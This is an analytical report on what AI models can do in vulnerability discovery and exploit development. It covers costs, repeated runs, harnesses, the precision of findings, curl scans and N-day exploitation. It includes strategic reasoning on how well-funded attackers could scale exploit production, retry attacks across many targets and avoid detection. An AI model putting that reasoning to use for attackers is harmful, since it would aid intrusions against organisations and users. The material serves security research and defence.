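In practice, people have often spent as much on checking findings as on running the models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) breaks down the cost of finding and fixing flaws in much the same way. Two of the three work at Bynario, a security company. Anthropic said its OpenBSD search produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48, the search cost at most $417 to $833 per finding, before any checking. In the Firefox work with Opus 4.6, Mozilla accepted 22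 of the 112 reports as vulnerabilities, and the rest were also real bugs. Pesoli and colleagues assume each report takes half an hour to two hours of expert time, at $100 to $250 an hour. On those assumptions, checking adds $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, but nobody has published the hours Mozilla actually spent.

A model with a low price per token can still cost about as much per result as a more expensive one. Provos found that GLM 5.1 needed 27 million tokens on average to finish an investigation that took Anthropic's models about 10 million. The extra tokens cancelled most of the discount, bringing the total close to the $30 he paid with Sonnet 4.6. Cheap models save the most on tasks they can already do reliably. AISI paid $0.28 per task with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models solved every time.

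In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, the weak model's 298 runs would cost about $27 instead of $355, but checking would still cost $29,800 unless that work also became cheaper.

### Why extra runs find less and less

The formula applies to a single flaw. Using one average value of *p* for a whole program would be misleading, because a model finds some flaws in almost every run and others hardly ever. The table below shows two cases for a program with 100 flaws, of which a model finds 10 in an average run. The middle column assumes that every flaw has a 10% chance of being found in each run. The right-hand column assumes that 20 flaws have a 45% chance, 40 have a 2.5% chance and 40 have no chance.

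| Runs | Found if all flaws are equally hard | Found if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 65 | 29 |
| 30 | 96 | 41 |
| 100 | 100 | 57 |
| 300 | 100 | 60 |

The first run gives the same result in both cases. After 30 runs, a buyer who expected 96 flaws has found 41, and another 270 runs find only 19 more.

Cloudflare's experience fits the right-hand column better. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that one run of the company's original audit tool found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, mostly the simpler ones. Repeat runs of Cloudflare's current harness keep finding new bugs, which suggests a long tail of harder ones. If each bug had a 50% chance of being found per run, five runs would catch 97% of them and later runs would find almost nothing. Some of the new findings may come from changes to the prompts and the code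 between runs.

Cloudflare gets more from its extra runs by using a harness that records which types of attack it has searched for in each part of the code, then sends agents to the gaps. Each follow-up pass costs about half as much as the first search. The security company Aikido tested plain repetition by running ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. PentesterLab (2026) reports that pooling the three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the models, but also produced more findings to check.

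Running a model repeatedly can also repeat its mistakes. In Fort's test on the repaired FreeBSD function, three of the six models raised a false alarm in all three runs, so a majority vote across any one of those models' runs would have confirmed the error. A vote among all six models would also have failed, because four of them were wrong most of the time. Cloudflare uses one model to search for flaws and another to triage the results, and requires a working test for each confirmed finding. The test is a better safeguard than the second model, because two models can misread the code in the same way, but a nonexistent flaw can't crash the unmodified program.

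More runs can't help if *p* is zero, but failed runs alone can't prove that it is. If 300 independent runs all fail, an experimenter can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 1%. A few failures by an older model therefore can't settle the dispute between antirez and the proof-of-work essay, and almost all published comparisons use ten or fewer attempts.

### Longer runs instead of more runs

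A buyer can also spend money on longer runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau.

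A rough extrapolation shows how much this could help a rich attacker. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens. If the 59% gain was for Opus 4.6, it averaged about 10 steps with 10 million tokens, so the tenfold increase added about 6 steps. If each further tenfold increase added 6 more, Opus 4.6 would match Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps with a billion tokens, at a cost of about $850. It would average all 32 with about 50 billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $40,000, which a state could easily afford. But 50 billion tokens is about 500 times the most AISI tested, and the trend would break if the model could not get past a step, as may have happened when GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11.

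The stronger model may also be cheaper on this task. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $425, half the $850 that Opus 4.6 might need to get equally far. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* gives a much higher figure of $12,500, which is what 100 million tokens would cost if Anthropic charged the output price for all of them. Agents spend most of their tokens rereading earlier text, which costs far less.

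Splitting a token budget into many short runs can waste it. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would all have failed, while one run of 100 million might have succeeded. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Many short runs suit the search for flaws because an agent can examine one file in a fairly short run.

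Older models may also make poorer use of long runs. AISI and Irregular conclude in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. A summary of that work, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, adds that older models levelled off quickly because they planned badly and lost track of what they had done, while models released after November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. The range study saw no plateau in its models, so whether a model levels off probably depends on the task. Where older models do level off, the case for replacing a stronger model with many cheap runs is weaker, because extra money buys the most progress from the models that are already best.

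### Swapping the model and keeping the harness

The argument for cheap runs also depends on the buyer's harness. In Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini's *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, the security company Hacktron ran eight models, one at a time, in its own harness on Fider, an open-source web application. The models had no internet access and had to find 15 flaws that the maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. The score gives more weight to severe flaws.

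| Model in Hacktron's harness | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical flaws found, of 3 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 2 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 3 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 2 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 | 2 | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 6 | 1 | 46% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 6 | 1 | 46% |
| MiniMax M3 | 3 | 0 | 20% |

GPT-5.5 scored 49% in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which was lower than two open-weight models scored in Hacktron's harness. An attacker with a good harness and a cheap model could therefore do better than one who simply buys the best model. But Hacktron's harness also improved GPT-5.5's score, and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by 29 points when both used it. Hacktron sells security testing and works with OpenAI, so it had an interest in both results.

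All four open-weight models missed the same critical flaw, which let an outsider take over an account. Pedhapati and colleagues argue that some flaws are beyond a given model whatever harness it uses. They may be right, but one reported run per model is too few to show it. If each open-weight model had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, all four would still miss it 41% of the time. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, which could also be bad luck, though Hacktron suspects Opus's safeguards.

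In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl, who works for the security group Allurity, found that splitting one long review prompt into several focused ones helped stronger models more. On a financial application, findings rose from 22 to 43 for Opus 4.6 and from 28 to 54 for GLM-5, but only from 12 to 17 for the much smaller Gemma 4. These are raw counts that may include false findings. If the pattern holds for real flaws, a well-funded team that invests in its harness makes every model more useful, but the weaker models still don't catch up with the stronger ones.

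Vendors report larger gains from specialised systems. Fluid Attacks tested five setups on 100 real flaws and 100 harmless decoys. Its own scanner, running the small model GPT-5 mini, caught 72% of the flaws at $16.92 per finding, while two general coding agents missed more than 90%. The company sells the scanner, which gives it an interest in the result. Each test case was also a short piece of code, so the test measured how well the setups recognise flaws, not how well they search for them.

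### Three models and almost no overlap

Echo, the software security company that compiled the figures on Mythos's unchecked findings, published a comparison of three models in November 2026. It ran Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 on two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, with the same harness and the same checks. The models produced 446 findings, and 121 distinct issues remained after Echo removed duplicates, false positives and issues an attacker could not reach. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three, according to IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's announcement.

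So little overlap suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals several times and counting how many they have caught before. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of issues in Echo's three projects. Suppose the projects contain *N* findable issues, and each model has the same chance *q* of finding any of them, independently of the others. The three models should then make 3*Nq* detections in total, and Echo's counts give 100 + (2 × 20) + (3 × 1), or 143. At least one model should find *N*(1 − (1 − *q*)³) of the issues, and the actual number was 121. Solving the two equations gives a *q* of about 0.16 and an *N* of about 293. By this estimate, the models together missed more than half of the issues.

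The estimate fits Echo's counts almost perfectly, but its assumptions are wrong. Some issues are easier to find than others, so the models tend to find the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes *N* too low. If each model specialises in different types of flaw, the overlap shrinks and *N* comes out too high. False findings also inflate *N*, because each usually comes from only one model. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues the models had rated High or Critical, and 13 did not work at all. If all 13 came from single models, removing them cuts the estimate from 293 to about 240. Echo did not test the other 66 issues this way.

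The study also can't separate differences between models from differences between runs, because each model ran only once on each project. On average, a model found 48 of the 121 issues, or 39%. Cloudflare's single runs found about half of what several runs found. Three runs of one model might therefore have disagreed almost as much as Echo's three models did. For example, only Mythos 5.1 caught one of the flaws in the JavaScript package. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code and that GPT-5.6 Sol had examined it while looking for a different kind of attack. Either model might have caught the flaw on another run.

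The search cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. Mythos 5.1 had the most findings that passed the checks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did best on one project, and GLM-5.3 found real issues that both of the others missed. One Mythos search cost as much as almost 14 GLM-5.3 searches. If 14 GLM-5.3 runs were independent and each had the 16% chance from the estimate above, together they would find about 92% of the issues. Real runs would find fewer, for the reasons in the previous section. Echo could have run this test for about $308, and it would have been the most direct test of the fan-out argument so far.

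Echo sells a service that runs several models, so the result suits its business, but others have reached similar conclusions. AISI used several frontier models to attack a copy of one of its own systems and found that the models had different strengths and each found something worth fixing. In Nohl's test, only two of 53 categories of flaw were caught by all four models, although one model had reviewed only one of the two programs.

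A well-funded team can probably replace much of what a new model offers for discovery by running a mixture of older ones, as long as it can check their findings cheaply. Epoch AI notes that vulnerability discovery often suits many searchers working in parallel. The team would still miss any flaw that all of its models overlook, and it would need more people to check the results. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic itself blames a lack of reviewers for the many Mythos findings that nobody outside the company has examined.

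### Building exploits and buying them

Failed exploits are much easier to reject than false findings, because a program can test automatically whether an exploit works. This removes most of the checking work, so running an older model many times should work well for exploits if the model has any real chance of success.

The Firefox experiment gives a rough idea of that chance. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts with Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits, or $2,000 per exploit. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 95% chance of at least one exploit would cost about $6,000. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. If Mythos Preview used as many tokens as Opus 4.6, at five times the price, each exploit cost about $110. That is about 18 times cheaper than with Opus 4.6, although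 a rich attacker could afford either.

Those exploits worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's protections, and the browser's other defences would have stopped the two from Opus 4.6. It is unclear whether more attempts would have helped earlier models on harder tests, where they scored zero. Some failures also occur because the flaw can't be exploited. Epoch AI reports that ExploitGym's creators think only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all, even with the standard protections switched off. Counting only the flaws that probably can be exploited, Mythos Preview's success rate was about 27%, not 17%.

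States and their suppliers can also buy exploits. In 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for Chrome. At $85 a run, $5 million would pay for about 59,000 runs of Opus 4.6. If the runs were independent and each had a one in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 95%. The price difference between two models therefore hardly matters to such a buyer.

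But the market price covers more than finding a flaw. Pesoli and colleagues point out that buyers pay for an exploit that works reliably, that nobody else has and that the target is unlikely to detect. An exploit that a model builds in a test environment may have none of these qualities, and making it usable takes experts. Such experts also make older models more useful. The Arizona State University group's agent, for example, needed one idea from a person to get past the obstacle in its Linux exploit. A team with such experts may therefore be able to use an older model to exploit a flaw that the model couldn't exploit alone.

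Experts are also the part of this process that even a rich attacker cannot quickly get more of. A state that could already build or buy a few exploits a year gains little from a model that builds one more. It gains much more if the model builds a hundred while the state's experts work on other things, or exploits a new flaw before the target installs the fix. More runs of an older model would give the same result only if they succeeded often enough without help, and the evidence suggests that they don't on hard targets. Exploit building is therefore the stage where a stronger model is most likely to give even a rich attacker a step change. The change would be more in how many exploits the attacker gets, and how quickly, than in whether it can get any single one.

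Many of these attackers also have other options. Pesoli and colleagues note that stealing a password, bribing an insider or deceiving an employee can be cheaper and more reliable than developing an exploit, so cheaper exploits may not change which method an attacker chooses.

### Long attacks

Repetition works best when a failed attempt uses up only tokens, as on a cyber range, where the tester can reset the network and start again. Epoch AI notes that, apart from Mythos Preview, every model AISI had tested on Cooling Tower by June 2026 failed all ten attempts. Ten failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, so a hundred more attempts on the range with an older model might well have produced a success.

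A real network doesn't reset between attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. A model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts would eventually get in 56% of the time. A model that succeeds in 1% would get in only 5% of the time, however many attempts it could afford, because the defenders would usually notice it first.

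A good harness can reduce the number of full runs needed. If a model has a 90% chance of getting past each of 32 steps, it finishes the whole chain in only 3.4% of runs and needs about 86 runs for a 95% chance of success. A harness that saves its position after each step and retries only the step that failed needs about 36 single-step attempts on average, slightly more than the 32 in one full run. This works only if failed steps leave no trace and the harness can detect when a step has succeeded. It doesn't help with a step that the model cannot do at all.

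Attackers who do not care which network they break into can avoid the problem by moving on to another target. A criminal group whose agent succeeds against one company in a hundred can try a thousand companies and expect ten victims. A state targeting one particular ministry does not have that option, so it has more reason to pay for the strongest model it can get. It could also rehearse on a copy of the ministry's network, where failures use up only tokens. But the copy has to match the real network closely, including its defences, and the attacker may have to break in first to learn what those are.

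## Which flaws models miss and which they invent

Much of the evidence on AI discovery comes from memory errors, which ordinary software can confirm, while other flaws need different proof. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. On 2 November, about two-thirds of its 90 or so CVE records concerned memory errors. Only two were labelled as broken authorisation, where a program lets users do things reserved for others.

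| Type of flaw | What a reviewer has to see | What an agent can use as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local memory error | A few lines of code | A crash that a memory checker or debugger records |
| Chain across files | How a value travels between distant functions | A crash or other visible effect, if the agent can build an input that gets all the way through |
| Missing permission check | Which user may do what | A test in which one account reads or changes another's data |
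| Broken business rule | What the application is supposed to allow | A forbidden result, but only once someone has worked out the rule |
| Weak design or deployment | How the parts fit together and whom the owner trusts | A demonstration on the installed system, or an expert's judgement |
| Hardware fault | How the physical chip behaves | Measurements on the device |

An agent can miss a flaw that spans several files by forgetting one detail as it traces the code. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library that reads data files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6 with the full source code, narrowed about 140 suspicious places to six, then dismissed the real flaw. It reasoned that the library reserves memory for a certain number of items and then writes the same number. But the library multiplies that number by eight to get the size in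 bytes, and if the number is huge, the result wraps round to a small value, so the library reserves too little memory. Running the library under a memory checker confirmed the flaw.

In large programs, models often miss real flaws and report ones that don't exist. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex searched whole C and C++ projects for 110 known flaws and found 60% of them on average. Only 32% of their reports were correct. The agents missed some flaws because they had not followed every path through the code.

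### When nothing crashes

A missing permission check causes no crash to detect. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Graylog, an application for managing logs. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens only for themselves, but the program checked whether a user could create tokens without checking whose account the token was for. A user could therefore get a token with an administrator's powers, and the server's reply looked the same as for a legitimate request.

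To prove an access control flaw, an agent has to compare what different users can do. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), comparing the server's replies can reveal that a user has read someone else's data, but can't automatically show that the user has changed it. The study therefore inspects the database directly, which a tester who sees the application only from outside can't do.

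With a business rule, the agent must also work out what the rule is. A shop may let customers cancel an order after payment but not after delivery, and the code may not state this anywhere. *LogicScan* (Liu and Li, 2026) takes its rules from mature smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and checks whether a new contract lacks any of their safeguards. This method can't help with a rule that no earlier contract needed.

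The evidence is thinnest for flaws in design, deployment and hardware. A database that anyone on the internet can reach may be a serious mistake or a deliberate public service, and only its owner knows which. Lbath and colleagues leave network configuration out of their survey because it has no comparable check of correctness. Hardware can be flawed even when the software is correct. The Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, let programs read protected memory because of how certain processors worked, so an agent with only the source code could not have confirmed it. High scores on memory errors are therefore a poor guide to how well models would do on these flaws.

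### Five web applications and a testing method

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues tested eight models for both false alarms and missed flaws. Six were general models: GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tested two security models of their own, so they had an interest in showing that general models fall short.

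The false-alarm figures come from a test in which the models judged the source code of 150 short functions, about half of them harmless. The general models wrongly flagged between 15% (Codex 5.3) and 46% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the harmless functions. Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flawed functions but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. The company's own defensive model had the lowest false-alarm rate, 10%, and caught 85% of the flaws. Even a 10% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 harmless functions.

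In the other half of the study, agents attacked five web applications without seeing their source code. Dahiya and colleagues had built 118 known flaws into the applications. The table adds up their results for Claude Code.

| What the agent had | Flaws found, of 118 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 17 | 14% |
| A request, a browser and web-testing tools | 36 | 31% |
| The same tools and a testing method | 83 | 70% |
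| A testing method, with ordinary code confirming each finding | 68 | 58% |

The study's abstract gives figures for the first two rows that are lower than these totals, 4–8% and 10–19%. Both sets of figures support the main result that the method helped much more than the tools did. The method assigns a separate agent to each family of similar flaws. An agent looking for missing permission checks, for example, stays logged in as several users, repeats each request as a different user and compares the replies.

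The method did not prevent false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it to find 48 of the flaws, but also reported 45 that did not exist. Dahiya and colleagues therefore built a version in which ordinary code, not the model, compares the evidence and decides whether a flaw is real. They say both that this version cannot produce false positives and that its false-positive rate is below 20%. The new version found 15 fewer flaws than the one that relied on the model's judgement.

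The method may also find few flaws beyond the kinds it was written to find. In two of the applications, the version with automatic confirmation found all 30 flaws in a few families and none of the other 23. The same people wrote the method and the applications, so a fairer test would use somebody else's software.

### Real business rules, with the names removed

The October test by Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University is stronger evidence on newer models. It uses 132 flaws that researchers had found in real applications and published since January 2025. Yang and colleagues removed product names, version numbers and other clues to make the flaws harder to recognise. Each agent received an ordinary user's account and made one attempt with the source code and one without, with 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt.

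Hidden instruments in each application recorded whether the agent had caused the forbidden effect. In the Graylog case, they triggered only if an unauthorized user obtained a working token for someone else. Yang and colleagues checked that the known attack triggered the instruments in the flawed version and failed in the repaired one. The instruments give reliable proof, but people could build them only because they already knew the flaw. An agent searching for an unknown flaw has to work out for itself what would count as a violation.

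The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts (27% with source code and 20% without). Six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. The most common cause of failure was not working out the rule that the flaw broke, which accounted for 35% of all failed attempts and 59% of those by Opus 4.8. In one application, GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects but did not infer that a user with read-only access should not be able to see an unpublished release.

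Agents also misjudged their own results. For example, MiniMax M2.5 treated a standard success code from the server as proof of a break-in, although the page showed that access was denied.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. GPT-5.4 got no credit for the four other defects it found, and with only one attempt per setting, the results depend a lot on luck. Yang and colleagues then chose ten flaws that all six agents had missed and allowed up to an hour and $50 per attempt. Eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded, on three of the flaws. Five of those eight finished within the original limits, so a fresh attempt or a newer model seems to have mattered more than the extra budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, new to the test, succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear from this test whether the newest models have overcome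 the problem.

On 20 of the flaws, the agents' success rate rose from 21% to 41% when Yang and colleagues put the software's name back. Some of that gain came from remembering published flaws, which can't help with a zero-day. But the agents also remembered how the software worked, and a real attacker usually knows what software the target runs. The rate for new flaws in well-known software could therefore lie between the two figures.

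### Programs without source code

Agents can find some flaws without source code. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could reverse-engineer closed-source software. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested agents using older models on 20 Windows components, with code reconstructed by a decompiler. The test covered one type of flaw, in which two requests collide and the program misuses memory. Of the 379 functions that another program could call, 64 had such a flaw.

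Codex, running GPT-5.4, found 61 of the 64 flaws and raised 5 false alarms. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, found 49 and raised 17. These figures combine each agent's best of three runs on every component. A conventional analyser found at most 35, in a setting that also raised 216 false alarms.

Proving a flaw was harder than suspecting one, and weaker models trailed the best by much more at proof. Neither agent could produce a crash in any of 40 test cases with its default tools, which did not let it run a test program against Windows. With tools for starting the component, running a test and reading the debugger's output, Codex proved 22 cases and Claude Code 26. In the researchers' own harness, the small model Haiku 4.5 found 42 of the 64 flawed functions but proved only 5 of the 40 cases, while Opus 4.6 found all 64 and proved 27.

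Zheng and colleagues got similar precision on programs that were harder to analyze because the developer had also removed the names of functions and variables. Their system traces how outside data reaches a dangerous operation, then runs the program to confirm the flaw. It found 90% of the known flaws in their test, and they reported no false positives among 623 candidates that they checked exhaustively. Several of the researchers work at the security company Bynario. Both studies concern memory errors, so they provide no evidence that agents could find a broken business rule without source code.

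### Two scans of curl

Maintainers decide what counts as a flaw in real software, whereas benchmark designers define it in advance. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl project judged a Mythos report. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers worldwide. In May, someone with access to Mythos used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code on the project's behalf and sent back the results.

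The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described limitations already mentioned in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier AI tools.

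The scan is weak evidence for that comparison, because curl is an unusual sample. Its developers have rewritten the average line about four times, fuzzers have tested the code for years, and several firms have audited it. Earlier AI tools had also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledges that the first tools had easier bugs to find than Mythos did. The agents also rechecked their findings only by rereading the source code, whereas Anthropic's own harness has the model run the program.

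A larger sample came in November, when curl joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for important open-source projects. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five real vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three reports that were not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

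Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real defect, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. Many of the reported flaws also required combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use.

Stenberg's complaints about AI reports had changed by then. Earlier reports had been full of what he calls "stupidity and lies", which had practically disappeared since spring 2026. In the autumn, curl was receiving hundreds of reports, all written with some help from AI. Most were accurate, and many included a working demonstration of the problem. His new complaint was the time it took to read so many long reports about mostly minor defects.

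The curl reports also show that a search limited to memory errors would miss most of the project's vulnerabilities. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents memory errors would have avoided only 14 of them.

### How often the findings are right

Anthropic's own programme provides the largest measurement of precision on real software. Its 22 May update covered 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms assessed nearly all of them, and Anthropic assessed a few itself. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings from all of Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2%.

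These figures are more comparable to curl's 91% than to its 11%, because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm judges the flaw to be real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not plan to fix it. A maintainer may decline to fix a flaw, for example, because outsiders can't normally reach the code. Anthropic warns that the count is only one proxy for impact and that the number of fixes is more reliable. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws by November, though many others were still waiting for attention.

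The reviewed findings are again not a random sample, because the firms started with those that seemed most serious. By November, they had checked about one in six of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objected that the May report gave totals without the details behind them. Anthropic has since published individual findings, but only after the agreed period of secrecy has ended.

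Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubted the precision figure for another reason. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data seller VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's public record contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). But a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the entry's details changes its digital fingerprint.

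Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms were less harsh, and in the May sample 1,094 of the 1,587 valid findings (69%) kept a high or critical rating. Some of this drop would occur even if Claude overrated and underrated flaws equally often, because Anthropic prioritizes findings with high ratings, and those are more likely to be overrated. People review fewer of the findings that Claude rated low, so serious flaws that it underrated are less likely to be noticed. Stenberg also finds models poor at judging severity, but adds that human reporters have the same problem.

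### Why a clean scan does not mean safe code

Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision rather than recall because reviewers can check every flaw a model reports in real software but cannot count the ones it misses.

Even when a test has an answer key, the key can be incomplete. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents attacking web applications reported real flaws missing from the key, including some previously unknown ones. Lee and colleagues compiled their list of 64 flawed Windows functions from what the agents had found and what other researchers had reported. A flaw that everyone missed would not be on the list, so finding all 64 does not prove perfect recall.

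A scan that finds nothing may therefore be weak evidence that the code is safe. Suppose an application has five broken business rules, and an agent has a 23% chance of finding each, the rate Opus 4.8 achieved in Yang and colleagues' test. If the chances are independent, the agent will miss all five about 27% of the time. With a 90% chance of finding each, it would miss all five only once in 100,000 scans. The application's owner usually doesn't know the agent's chance of finding each flaw, and so can't tell how much confidence to place in an empty report.

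The May report on curl stated that Mythos had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities and that problems in the most heavily used parts of the code were unlikely. Stenberg wrote that it "correctly" found none there, but nobody could have known that the result was correct. Six months later, Anthropic's scanner found the five vulnerabilities that the project accepted, although some may have been in code added since May. Stenberg hopes to keep scanning curl with Mythos and other models until they stop finding new problems. Even then, flaws that none of those models can recognise may remain.

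## What attackers have gained

Attackers can exploit flaws that defenders' scans missed and flaws whose fixes many operators have not yet installed. AI's benefit to them in either case is harder to measure than a model's test scores, because attackers don't publish their results. Demonstrations can show what someone can do with AI, and incidents can show what at least one attacker has done, but only records covering many attacks can show whether attackers in general have become faster. In 2026 the demonstrations and incidents suggested large gains, but the public records up to the summer showed almost no change.

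### A reporter and a team of experts

In November 2026, Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, found a flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for the software behind many websites. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes six hours of work with two free AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested plugins that manage files, and Otto chose WPIDE, which runs on more than 40,000 sites. The flaw lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An outside organisation confirmed it 24 hours after Otto reported it, and it now has a CVE record. CyberScoop, the news site that published the account, calls the flaw critical.

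Otto concludes that for many types of bug "the barrier for discovery has disappeared", which is a lot to infer from one plugin. Otto writes about security for a living and avoided heavily studied software. Other beginners may have tried and failed without writing about it. Even after finding the flaw, an attacker would still need to trick an administrator.

Experts report gains too. In September, the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that took over iPhones and Android phones through calls in the messaging app WeChat, even if nobody answered. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog on software and AI, quotes Calif's announcement. Working with AI, the team found the flaw and wrote a first working exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Calif says a worm on this scale used to take a larger team months. Its staff decided what to target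 and how to test the worm safely, and the company says AI can already do most of the work.

Neither case had a comparison group, so neither gives a reliable figure for the speed-up. Calif's "months" is its own estimate of how long the job would have taken before, and Calif may have picked its best result to announce. To measure the effect, an experimenter would give people of similar skill the same targets, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. The nearest evidence is RAND's earlier study, in which AI gave non-experts no significant gain, but RAND's later work makes that result a poor guide to current models.

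### How a fix gives away the flaw

The best measurements of speed are for N-days, which are flaws that already have a fix. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what mistake the fix corrects. This used to be slow work for specialists, which gave operators time to update. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

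*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone. The test covered 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, each model received the changed source code. Windows source code is secret, so for those fixes each model received the old and new programs, a partial reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice about the flaw. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, with no internet access. Ordinary software checked the results, for example by confirming that a Firefox exploit worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one.

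| Result | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash from a Firefox fix | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Working exploit from a Firefox fix | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Crash from a Windows fix | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Full control from a Windows fix | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. The median Firefox fix was public in the source code for 19 days before Mozilla delivered it to users, so an attacker with this model could have had an exploit ready more than two weeks before anyone could install the fix. For Windows, the eight exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service takes about seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

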